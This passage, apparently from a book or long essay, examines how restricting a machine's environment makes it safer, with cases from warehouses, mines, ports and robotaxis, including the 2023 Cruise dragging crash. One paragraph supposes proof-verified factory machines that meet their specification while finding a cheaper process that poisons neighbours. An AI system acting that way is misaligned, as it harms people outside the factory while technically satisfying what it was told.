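H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

The simple mechanism works wherever the general one works and all the constraints hold, and it may also work elsewhere.

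These constraints are environment assumptions, which Jackson and Zave call W. Horswill also records how each one simplifies the design, so an engineer can tell which part will fail if a constraint no longer holds. If the laboratory buys a patterned carpet in a distinctive colour, Polly needs a colour detector instead of a texture detector, but the other two steps remain valid.

The same method explains how Polly finds its way. The building's corridors form a grid, so the robot needs no route planner and can turn north at a junction whenever its destination lies to the north. It doesn't have to remember which way it has decided to go, because it is already facing that way.

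Horswill mostly uses the method to explain robots that already work. He admits that he rarely understands a building and his sensors well enough to write a robust program on the first try, and he treats each constraint as a partial theory that needs testing. MIT also had no obligation to keep its carpet plain, whereas a closed environment, in the sense of the earlier sections, has someone who enforces the constraints.

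### The dishwasher and the envelope

In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), the philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "enveloping" to mean fitting a place to the limited abilities of a machine. His standard example is the dishwasher. It can't recognize a plate or see whether one is clean, but it sprays hot water around a closed box in which a rack holds the plates within reach of the jets. A humanoid robot at the sink would have to recognize each item, and might wash a tablet computer by mistake.

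Floridi claims that driverless vehicles were having less trouble because their surroundings suited them better, not because machines had become truly intelligent. He offers no measurement to separate the two causes. His explanation fits the Heathrow pods, which opened the same year. It fits less well with the camera-guided cars at San Diego, which navigated by lane markings that highway departments had painted for human drivers.

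His later work describes enveloping as turning difficult tasks, which require skill, into complex ones, which require a lot of computation. He notes that the rules of chess define every possible move, so a program can generate its own games and learn from them, whereas the rules of football only forbid certain things and leave players free to do anything else. By this comparison, a driverless metro is like chess and a city street is like football.

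An envelope that helps a machine succeed doesn't necessarily make it safe. Floridi observes in *Enveloping the World* that some pressing problems in computer security and financial markets arise inside highly enveloped environments. In these environments, all the relevant data are machine-readable and programs can act on them within fractions of a second, which Perrow would have called tight coupling.

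### Can an envelope hold a system that nobody understands?

In *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), Scott Robbins made envelopment a test of whether people should accept a machine. He argues that an opaque system, one whose reasoning nobody can follow, is acceptable if people know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries. They can then decide where to allow it. Even if they know only that a machine swings hammers and rotating blades, they can conclude that it belongs only in a protected arena.

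| Machine | What it takes in | What it can do | Robbins's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | Positions on a Go board | Make a legal move | Acceptable |
| Cortis, which listens to emergency calls | Live sound from the call | Report a likely cardiac arrest, or not | Acceptable |
| A skin cancer classifier | Pictures of moles | Answer "malignant" or "not malignant" | Acceptable if it is effective for the patients concerned |
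| A driverless car | Almost anything that happens on a road | Steer, accelerate and brake | Not acceptable without an envelope |

The argument is strongest for AlphaGo. Robbins notes that it would stay harmless even if someone fed it security camera footage from all over the world, because it could still only make moves in Go. The same reasoning applies to Bloomfield and Rushby's unmanned aircraft, which is confined to airspace where it cannot hurt anyone. Nobody needs to understand how such a system works to keep it safe within an envelope, because every possible output is harmless.

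The skin cancer classifier is different because a wrong answer can kill. Its inputs are known only in the sense that they are pictures of moles, and even a greyscale picture 200 pixels square with 256 shades has 256⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, a number with about 96,000 digits. Robbins mentions classifiers that do poorly on darker skin because developers trained them mostly on fair-skinned patients. Pictures of moles on dark skin still fall within the stated boundary. The case for using the classifier has to rest on tests with patients like those it will serve, and the envelope only determines which patients to test it on. Such tests may be enough for diagnosis, where a system that errs a few times in a hundred can still be useful, but they can't demonstrate the failure rates that airliners need.

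Robbins argues that if Cortis misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without the system. That holds only if the emergency operator listens as carefully as before. An operator who has learned to trust Cortis may take the lack of an alert as evidence that there is no cardiac arrest. The system's effect then depends on how the operator responds, which is outside the envelope.

Robbins also considers whether the envelope should apply to a whole machine or to its parts. A driverless car contains many programs, and some, such as one that counts passengers, have clear inputs and outputs. He argues that each part needs its own envelope, but that people must judge the car as a whole because its turning and braking can hurt them. The Yokohama accident supports this view, since the parts had good records and the danger came from their combination.

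Robbins argues that using a self-driving car is unethical if the envelope it needs is too difficult to build. Elon Musk, by contrast, has argued that critics of autonomous cars are "killing people" by delaying a technology that would save lives. Robbins replies that enveloped systems leave plenty of room for innovation, but this doesn't meet the objection. If cars without an envelope crashed less often than human drivers, banning them would lead to more deaths. Robbins comes closer to an answer when he discusses a hypothetical robot that decides which hospital patients to treat first. He grants that the robot might do less harm than people do, but thinks nobody could establish this, least of all before using it. So the dispute over cars depends partly on whether anyone can measure their safety before exposing the public to them.

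### Whether people end up adapting to the machine

Someone who buys a dishwasher has to load it in a certain way and keep wooden spoons out. Floridi worried from the start that people might have to make much larger changes to how they live to suit their technologies, sometimes because the technologies wouldn't work otherwise. He hoped that if people noticed this in time, they could reject the worst changes, or at least put up with them knowingly.

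Syndicate published a symposium on Floridi's 2023 book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, with his replies. The commentators are mostly friendly, and Floridi accepts much of what they write. Alessandro Blasimme takes up the book's question of whether human wellbeing is the purpose of enveloping or people are also a means to enveloping. He gets the impression that readers may question the process but can't hope to stop it. Floridi answers that people can shape the outcome through better design. Massimo Durante suggests that spaces built for prediction could give governments new means of control. Floridi replies that digital technologies exert "relentless pressure" to make natural environments artificial, and that the open question is how people manage this.

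The history of guided roads suggests that people sometimes refuse to build the environment a machine needs. American highway departments never provided the automated lanes, and Pittsburgh never built its Skybus.

Whether an envelope is acceptable also depends on who can opt out of it. The owner of a dishwasher can still wash up by hand, but a pedestrian can't opt out of a street closed to walkers. Robbins imagines governments spending more and more on roads for driverless cars, while people who can't afford one drive on crumbling roads. He concludes that an envelope can itself be unethical, and that people should know what a machine would require before they accept it.

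### Inherent safety inside the model

Kush Varshney brought Kletz's principle into machine learning, but applied it to the model more than to its surroundings. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. Risk here means expected harm when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty means that they aren't. Ordinary training deals only with risk. It looks for the model h with the smallest average error on m examples,

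(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)],

where x is an input, y is the correct answer and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. A small average says little about inputs that are missing from the examples, or about a place where conditions differ from those in training.

Varshney illustrates inherently safe design with an airship whose designers avoid hydrogen instead of adding equipment to keep it from igniting. In a learned model, he treats accidental patterns in the training data as the hazard. If most photographs of malignant moles happened to include a ruler, a model might learn to look for rulers. He proposes leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome and requiring models that people can interpret, so that someone can find and remove such patterns. Both remedies may reduce accuracy on data similar to the training data.

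Leaving an input out of a model removes a hazard, much like leaving out the hydrogen. Interpretability looks more like a procedural measure in Hendershot's ranking, because it helps only if someone examines the model and notices that it relies on the ruler.

Varshney and Robbins disagree about medical diagnosis. Varshney considers it consequential enough to need more than a low average error, and he would accept a less accurate model that a doctor can inspect. Robbins thinks a cancer classifier works well because it doesn't use reasons that people can put into words, so requiring such reasons could remove its advantage. Testing both kinds of model on patients unlike those in the training data could show how much accuracy each loses.

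Varshney also suggests letting a model decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Developers often have the model do this when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. But that boundary is nearly arbitrary where the model has seen no examples, so a strange case may lie far from it and look clear. Varshney recommends always sending rare combinations of inputs to a person.

Restricting the surroundings would reduce the same uncertainty from outside the system, although he doesn't take that step. If a barrier keeps operating conditions close to training conditions, the average error on the examples becomes a much better guide to what will happen in use.

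### Places built for proof

Some advocates of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, have recently extended the idea to whole regions of the economy, which they would build for machines that reason by proof. In a factory without people, robots could follow marked paths instead of interpreting camera images, and they would not need to understand spoken instructions. People would place orders and collect goods at the boundary. Designers would focus on specifying what crosses that boundary and let the machines reorganize the inside as long as the proofs still held.

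Computer chips already work somewhat like this. The voltage in a wire can take any value, but chip designers build circuits that push it towards one of two levels, so that programmers can treat it as a one or a zero. Cosmic rays can disrupt a circuit, but this happens rarely enough that programmers can usually ignore it.

A factory is harder to specify than a wire. According to *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a proof shows that a system matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. The factory's designers might specify the product perfectly but forget to forbid toxic fumes. The machines could then find a cheaper process that poisons the neighbours, and every proof would still be valid. Removing people from the factory also doesn't make its contents less dangerous to those outside. If it stored as much hot cyclohexane as the Flixborough plant did,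 walls that kept every visitor out might still not contain an explosion.

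## Automated vehicles in ports, warehouses and mines

A container port, warehouse or open-pit mine usually has a single operator that buys the vehicles, prepares the ground they run on and decides who may enter. Automated highways never had such an operator. Since the 1990s, companies have put far more driverless vehicles on private sites than ever ran on guideways.

The operator of a closed site uses fences and gates to keep outsiders away. The vehicles find their position from markers in the floor or, outdoors, from satellites, and report it by radio. A central computer reserves space for each vehicle so that no two can use the same ground at once.

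Reservation works like railway block signalling in two dimensions. For example, a computer might divide a quay into numbered squares and let a vehicle move only if it holds every square it could touch before stopping. The vehicle releases each square after leaving it. A truck travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs about 31 metres of reserved road, or about 62 metres if mud halves its braking. Reservation can also cause a deadlock, as when one vehicle holds square 7 and needs square 8 while another holds 8 and needs 7. The planning software has to prevent deadlocks because they stop work, although they don't injure anyone.

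### Container carriers at Rotterdam

On 25 June 1993, the port company ECT opened what it calls the world's first automated terminal, in Rotterdam. Driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay cranes and the storage stacks, where automatic cranes unload them. The planners had seen driverless vehicles in a Mercedes factory, but ECT staff recall that those weren't built to carry 30 to 40 tonnes outdoors in salty air.

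A patent of the period, *Storage and trans-shipment system for containers* (European Patent Office, 1991), describes how such a carrier can steer without a track. It estimates its position from instruments such as wheel sensors and a gyroscope, and checks the estimate against a grid of transponders, metral strips or wires in the paving, because small errors add up. Without these checks, a carrier that misjudges distance by 1 per cent is a metre out after 100 metres, but it is only 2 centimetres out if it passes a transponder every 2 metres. An earlier design used guide cables under the surface, according to the application. With a grid, the operator can change a route in software without digging up the quay.

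The container stacks in such a terminal serve partly as a fence between the carriers and the landward side, where people drive lorries in to collect containers. ECT's system grew to more than 180 carriers and 90 stacking cranes, according to Cranes Today's *ECT upgrades systems*. Other ports were slow to follow. In *The Design and Assessment of Next Generation Automated Container Terminals*, Saanen, van Meel and Verbraeck could still name only ECT and a Hamburg terminal as having automated both the stacking and the transport from the quay.

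### Shelves behind a fence

In many Amazon warehouses, a low robot called a drive slides under a shelf unit, lifts it and carries it to the edge of a fenced floor, where a worker standing outside the fence takes an item from the shelf. The robot finds its position from codes stuck to the floor. Fortune (2019) reported that Amazon had more than 200,000 drives, twice as many as the year before.

Things fall off the shelves, so people sometimes have to enter the fenced area. Fortune describes a worker whose belt makes the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change route, so the exclusion zone moves with her. The belt protects only the person who wears it, so Amazon still needs the fence for everyone else.

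The fence keeps robots from running into pickers, but the robots also change the picker's job. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) compared injuries at robotic and conventional warehouses. An early summary of the study describes annual injury records from 141 Amazon sites for 2016 to 2020.

Burtch and colleagues used a triple-difference method, which compares changes in injury rates instead of their levels. If injuries per 100 workers rose from 4 to 5 at conventional sites and from 5 to 8 at robotic ones over the same period, the extra rise at the robotic sites would be 2, regardless of their higher starting rate. The method then subtracts any extra rise that also appears in a comparison the robots shouldn't affect. This removes the effects of lasting differences between sites, such as location, but can't rule out the effect of some other change that came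 with the robots.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains what the two classes of injury include.

| | Severe injuries | Non-severe injuries |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Broken bones, bad falls and others that make people miss work | Sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, often followed by lighter duties |
| Robotic sites against conventional ones | 40% lower | 77% higher |
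| Probable reason | Machines do the heavy lifting and long walks | Faster, more repetitive work |

With these percentages, total injuries rise if a conventional site has more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones.

The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites found the job less exhausting, but some reported having to pick two to three times as many items an hour. Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale.

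Raw injury rates seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54 per cent higher than at its other sites. Engadget reports that the news organization Reveal found a gap of 50 per cent for 2016 to 2019. Part of the contradiction is probably due to definitions, since both counts treat an injury as serious if it puts someone on light duty, whereas Burtch and colleagues would usually class it as non-severe. Raw rates also reflect every other difference between the sites, such as how many orders they handle.

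None of these figures isolates collisions with robots, so they don't measure how well the fence works. But robots that never touch anyone can still set a pace that injures people. Engineers who consider only collisions will miss this hazard, and a better fence won't reduce it. George Mason University recommends rotating tasks and setting realistic targets.

### Taking the fence away

In 2022 Amazon announced Proteus, a robot that moves carts through areas where employees walk. Without a fence, the robot itself has to stay far enough from people to stop in time. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025, sets out this approach for robot arms. (ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and fits a vehicle like Proteus better.) In simplified form, the protective distance is

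person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + a margin for sensor error.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. The distances below do not include the margin.

| Robot's speed | Person covers | Robot covers | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
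| 1.5 m/s | 1.9 m | 1.1 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.9 m | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |

A robot that moves carts can work much closer to people if it slows down, but then it moves fewer carts. A robot arm can also work in contact with people if it limits its force enough not to injure them.

The robot now needs simple perception. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around the robot and stops it if anything enters a set zone. Like the track sensors in Nuremberg, the scanner doesn't have to distinguish people from objects, so testers can certify it against a short specification, such as detecting a dark object as thin as a leg at a stated range. Many scanners cover only one horizontal plane near the floor, so they can miss a load that juts out above it, much as Polly could miss a low table with its legs set back.

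The Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* argues that making a robot stop reliably does not change workers' picking targets, and points to managers who raised quotas after robots arrived.

### Haul trucks among human drivers

Mines in Chile and Australia began using driverless haul trucks commercially in 2008. By 2022 there were 1,070 worldwide, 706 of them in Australia, according to figures reproduced in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023).

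A mine is harder to close off than a warehouse. Its roads move as the digging advances, and people still drive bulldozers, graders and water carts among the automated trucks. The crewed vehicles broadcast their position, and a screen in the cab shows the path reserved for each truck. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort that has it.

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) is a code of practice from the state regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum. Under the code, mine planners should control access, keep automated and human-driven machines apart where possible, and consider separate roads for light vehicles. The control system should be fail-safe. The reporting rules also treat stopping as the safe outcome, so a mine must report a truck that fails to stop on command but not one that fails to start. The code doesn't cover machines on rails, such as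 Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with driverless haul trucks in the regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021.

| Source of the trouble | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven vehicle in the truck's path | 18 | 7 collisions |
| Loss of grip on a wet road | 10 | 2 collisions, both with another driverless truck |
| Mechanical or electrical fault | 10 | Emergency braking or contact with an earth bank, for example |
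| Everything else | 15 | Includes communication problems, manual driving and a lightning strike |

The database gives no truck hours, so these counts show what goes wrong but not how often. The categories also overlap. In August 2014 at BHP's Jimblebar mine, an automated truck travelling at about 40 km/h turned into the path of a water cart, whose driver suffered minor injuries. The incident could be classed as a human driver being in the wrong place, but WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains that the truck was following a turning loop that existed only in the control system, and that nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. The driver had a screen that could show the truck's path, but he wasn't fully aware of where it was going.

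Some drivers may also rely on the trucks too much. In January 2018, the driver of a light vehicle went through an intersection less than 10 metres from a turning truck, which had braked to a stop. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver deliberately relied on the truck to stop.

Faults in the automation itself are harder to count. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a truck reversed into a parked one, apparently after a Wi-Fi failure. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the automated system had failed. The news report *Not so autonomous* quotes her as saying that the company's trucks had safely driven 24.7 million kilometres since 2012. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly some kind of communication error between the truck and the control room.

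### Two trucks that drove off

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes what happened after a communications trailer failed and two trucks stopped at an open pit in December 2019.

1. Staff assumed that the trucks had lost contact with the network and sent two operators to drive them away by hand.
2. The trucks were in fact still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system had put a protective zone, or "safety bubble", around those vehicles.
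3. Staff switched the nearby vehicles off in the control system, because they believed that no truck could move.
4. When they switched off the last one, the bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command while the operators were about to board.

One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. None of the trucks' components had failed, but the trucks couldn't detect a person about to climb aboard. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognizable in the field.

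A railway holds traffic when a track circuit fails. The mine's system did the same at first by protecting vehicles that had gone silent, but it treated a vehicle that staff had switched off as if it were no longer there. In a similar earlier incident, in October 2018, a worker restarted a stopped truck by hand and drove it into the path of another. The restarted truck wasn't yet broadcasting its position, so the approaching one didn't brake in time.

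### Wet roads

A human driver slows down in the rain and warns other drivers by radio. The driverless trucks can't detect a wet road, so they depend on traction controls and on staff who set lower speed limits for the affected stretches. Mines also water their roads, usually to keep dust down. In July 2017, an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost their grip on a road that had probably been overwatered. It braked to 9 km/h within its lane, then left its programmed path. This triggered much harder braking, and the truck slid into an earth bank, though engineers found that it had worked as designed.

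Stopping is therefore sometimes unsafe, although the code's reporting rules suggest otherwise. On a slippery slope, hard braking can turn a small deviation into a long slide, and at Jimblebar trucks that stopped suddenly after losing the network often left their lanes. In March 2019, two trucks travelling at only 14 and 27 km/h collided there in heavy rain. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub* notes that the 2015 code offers little guidance on rain beyond suspending work in adverse weather. The regulator, WorkSafe WA, now also has a code for mine traffic in general, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, which covers the design and upkeep of haul roads.

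### Comparing driverless and driven trucks

Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its automated sites, against 2.76 at its other sites. But most of the automated sites are in Australia, and the two groups of sites may differ in other ways. Automation also changes the roads, the traffic rules and the equipment in every other vehicle, so the tenfold gap doesn't show that the control system drives ten times better than a person.

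An automated truck has no driver to be hurt, however well or badly it is controlled. When lightning hit an empty truck in January 2018, a tyre exploded and damaged the cab, but nobody was inside. In Kletz's terms, this part of the safety gain is inherent because it does not depend on a sensor or a rule.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a fall at Jimblebar from 590 to 51 incidents per million hours between the financial years 2014 and 2018, as automation came in. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) reports a much smaller improvement for the same years at what seems to be the same mine, with averages of 968 for driven trucks and 866, or 11 per cent less, for driverless ones. The two sets of figures are almost certainly not based on the same incidents and hours. Pascoe and colleagues also found that the main hazard had changed from drivers'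 awareness to the condition of the road and objects on it.

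## Open roads, machine learning and incomplete hazard analysis

Driverless haul trucks depend on the mine to map their roads and put transmitters in the other vehicles. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, began a series of races for vehicles that would get no such help. The best entrant in the first race, held in the Mojave Desert, covered about 7 miles of a course more than 140 miles long. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, used lasers to find flat ground just ahead, learned the colours of that ground from its camera, and searched for the same colours further away. Stanley's software kept updating its description of the road, unlike that of Polly, the MIT robot, which relied on a fixed assumption about its carpet.

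The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on the streets of a closed air force base in California. The vehicles had to merge, park and give way around each other and cars with human drivers, and six of the eleven finalists finished. DARPA still restricted the environment by leaving out pedestrians and traffic lights, but the streets had no guide cables or magnets. Google hired several engineers from the races and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. By 2023, Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, were both carrying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel.

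### Why programmers don't write the rules

A pedestrian is hard to define in code. A definition such as "an upright shape between 1 and 2 metres tall, with two legs, moving at up to 3 metres per second" misses a toddler, a wheelchair user and a man kneeling to change a tyre. It is also hard to apply to camera images, because a camera delivers brightness values and nobody has defined "leg" in terms of brightness. Roadworks are harder still because they override the usual rules. Cones may lead traffic across a solid line, and a worker's raised hand may overrule a green light.

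With machine learning, developers collect images in which the pedestrians are already marked, so they don't have to define features such as legs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the training sets are so large that another AI system often marks the images, which casts doubt on the quality of the examples.

They also describe small changes to an image, invisible to a person, that make a trained classifier give a completely different answer. Researchers can prove that a network resists such changes, but only for networks much simpler than a self-driving car's object detector. Even that proof would not settle the main question of whether the network labels objects correctly, because a network can resist every such change and still label a pedestrian as a lamp post.

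### Where the hazard analysis stays incomplete

A hazard analysis needs a description of the machine's surroundings and of what the machine should do in them, and some idea of how it could go wrong. On an open road, all three remain incomplete, for different reasons.

In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton, then a safety director at the car-parts maker Bosch, writes that an automated car's surroundings change and are too complex to specify fully at design time. A list of road users from 2010, for example, would be unlikely to include rental electric scooters. Burton's method starts from the purpose of the system, divides driving into scenarios, such as entering a tunnel in the rain in steady traffic, and looks for the hazards in each. He acknowledges that it covers only known properties of the environment.

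Even a complete list of surroundings would not settle how the car should behave in them. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. For instance, a developer might require the car to leave 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist. On a narrow road, the car could then follow one cyclist for miles while impatient drivers overtake them both. Most people would accept slightly less room at low speed, though perhaps not if the cyclist were a child. If the developer leaves such questions to the training data, the data may record what drivers did rather than what they should have done.

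Learned components pose a separate problem because nobody can predict their errors from the design. *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) discusses the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A test car run by Uber first detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each new label made the software discard its prediction of her path and start again. That rule was an ordinary design mistake, which an engineer could have found by reading the code, but nobody could have predicted from the network's weights that this woman with this bicycle would produce a series of changing labels.

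Burton and McDermid use the term "assurance uncertainty" for the resulting doubt about the safety case. Suppose a developer claims that a car detects every person in time, and supports this with 100,000 test images in which the software missed nobody. This evidence applies only to people like those in the images. The developer's claim also assumes that they resemble everyone the car will meet, and that assumption depends on the same incomplete list of surroundings.

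The car industry's standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, covers cases in which every component works as designed but the design is inadequate. In the standard, triggering conditions are the circumstances that expose such a weakness. One known example is low sun that blinds a camera, which developers can deal with by adding a radar or keeping the car off the road at that hour. Under the standard, developers also keep searching for unknown conditions and argue that those still undiscovered are unlikely enough to be acceptable. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on how to set the numerical limit for what is acceptable. They also think some combinations of conditions are difficult or impossible to predict, so engineers need to build cars that stay safe in situations nobody foresaw.

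Statistics can help a little with the unknown conditions. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If test drivers log 2,000 odd events, and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, the method estimates that about 15 per cent of future odd events will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that future roads resemble the test roads, and it doesn't show what the new events will be or whether they will hurt anyone.

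### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman started to cross the far side of an intersection against a red signal. She passed in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. A Nissan driver hit her there, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and fled.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

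| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing while the robotaxi accelerates towards it at about 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has reached about 22 km/h |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider collisions between other road users |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
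| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, and afterwards identifies her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead. Braking at this moment would still avoid her |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software registers a side collision |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath |
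| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car might have continued for up to 30 metres, but the woman's legs caused one wheel to turn at a different rate from the others, and the software responded to this mismatch by stopping the car. The software never recognized that a person was under the car, although a side camera had her legs in view throughout.

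Cruise staff described the situation as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. Koopman accepts that the details were unpredictable, but argues that a person stranded in a traffic lane is in obvious danger, and that this pedestrian might just as well have seen the Nissan and run back in front of the robotaxi. Without foreseeing the collision with the Nissan, an analyst could still write down that someone in the next lane may suddenly enter this one. Hazards stated this generally cover many cases that nobody has listed, but a car that braked for everyone near its lane would hardly move in a city centre.

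The required behaviour wasn't clear either. While the woman was in its lane, the robotaxi sped up because a learned model predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California law on due care towards pedestrians at crossings. After the collision, the software could choose between an emergency stop and a stop in the outermost lane, and it chose the latter because it had misclassified the crash as a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software treat the position as unacceptable. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, and Koopman suggests the designers may also have been responding to public anger about stranded robotaxis that blocked streets.

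A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for a driver to react, plus more than a second to brake, and she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the impact. But Exponent concludes that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without finding out what had happened. The robotaxi reacted at least as well as a person would have, but was much worse at understanding what had happened.

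### How many miles are enough

Before that evening, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. How much this proves is a matter of arithmetic. If injuries occur at random at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn).

To rule out a rate r with 95 per cent confidence, a company has to drive until that chance falls to 5 per cent, which gives

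n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r.

Five million miles without an injury therefore rule out only injury rates above about one per 1.7 million miles. Fatal accidents are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles in the United States, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 death per 100 million miles, about as safe as the average driver | 300 million |
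| Ten times safer | 3 billion |
| A hundred times safer | 30 billion |

If one death occurs during the test, the first figure rises to about 474 million miles. The target in the last row isn't absurd. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the country's road deaths, would be a disaster. For airliners, the 95 per cent standard raises the billion test hours mentioned at the start to three billion.

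These numbers hold only under assumptions that a road test can easily violate. The test miles must be representative of the miles driven in service, so a million miles in sunny Arizona provide little evidence of how a car will perform in Boston snow. Testers must count every failure. The car and its surroundings must also stay the same.

Software updates routinely break the last assumption. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version then covers 12 million miles, which is only enough to show a rate below one death per 4 million miles, or 25 times the average driver's rate. A company will argue that most of the earlier evidence carries over. With conventional code, engineers can often show which functions a change leaves alone. Retraining a network may alter all its weights, so they have to repeat old tests, which catch only known failures.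 The September 2024 *Consent Order* from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires Cruise to report its material software updates every 90 days.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's record is a challenge to the view that an incomplete hazard analysis makes a car unsafe. By the end of January 2025, its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In a 2025 article in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road.

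| Crashes with other vehicles at intersections | Waymo's rate against the human benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 96% lower | 87% to 99% lower |
| An airbag went off | 91% lower | 76% to 98% lower |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent than among human drivers, and crashes of all types with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85 per cent less frequent. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. Waymo later reported similar results on its website for 96 million miles up to June 2025, with 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

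The figure for serious injuries is less certain than the others because it rests on so few crashes. If a fleet has 2 such crashes where the benchmark predicts 13, the reduction is 85 per cent. But a count of 2 is compatible with a true average between about 0.2 and 7.2, so the real reduction could lie between 45 and 98 per cent, though even 45 per cent would be a large improvement.

Waymo's employees did the analysis, using crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its first two reports on the San Francisco crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, it also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. However, Cruise did report the crash, so a count of crashes would have included it. A company would find it hard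 to hide many serious injuries on city streets full of witnesses, so misreporting is unlikely to account for differences this large.

The record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars injured people less often than human drivers did on those roads and with the software of that period. Nobody needs to understand the networks or list every hazard to reach this conclusion. It also weakens Robbins's doubt that anybody could establish such a thing, though Waymo could collect the evidence only by putting the cars among the public.

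The 57-million-mile record provides much less evidence about deaths. At the national average, human drivers would have about 0.6 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet of average drivers could easily have none. The record also provides little evidence about rare situations. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that difficult cases don't seem to become less frequent as developers work through them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each of which occurs once in a billion miles. Together they occur once every 100,000 miles. After 100 million miles, a fleet would have encountered about 1,000 of these events, of some 950 different kinds. If its engineers fixed all of those kinds perfectly, more than 90 per cent of the danger would remain.

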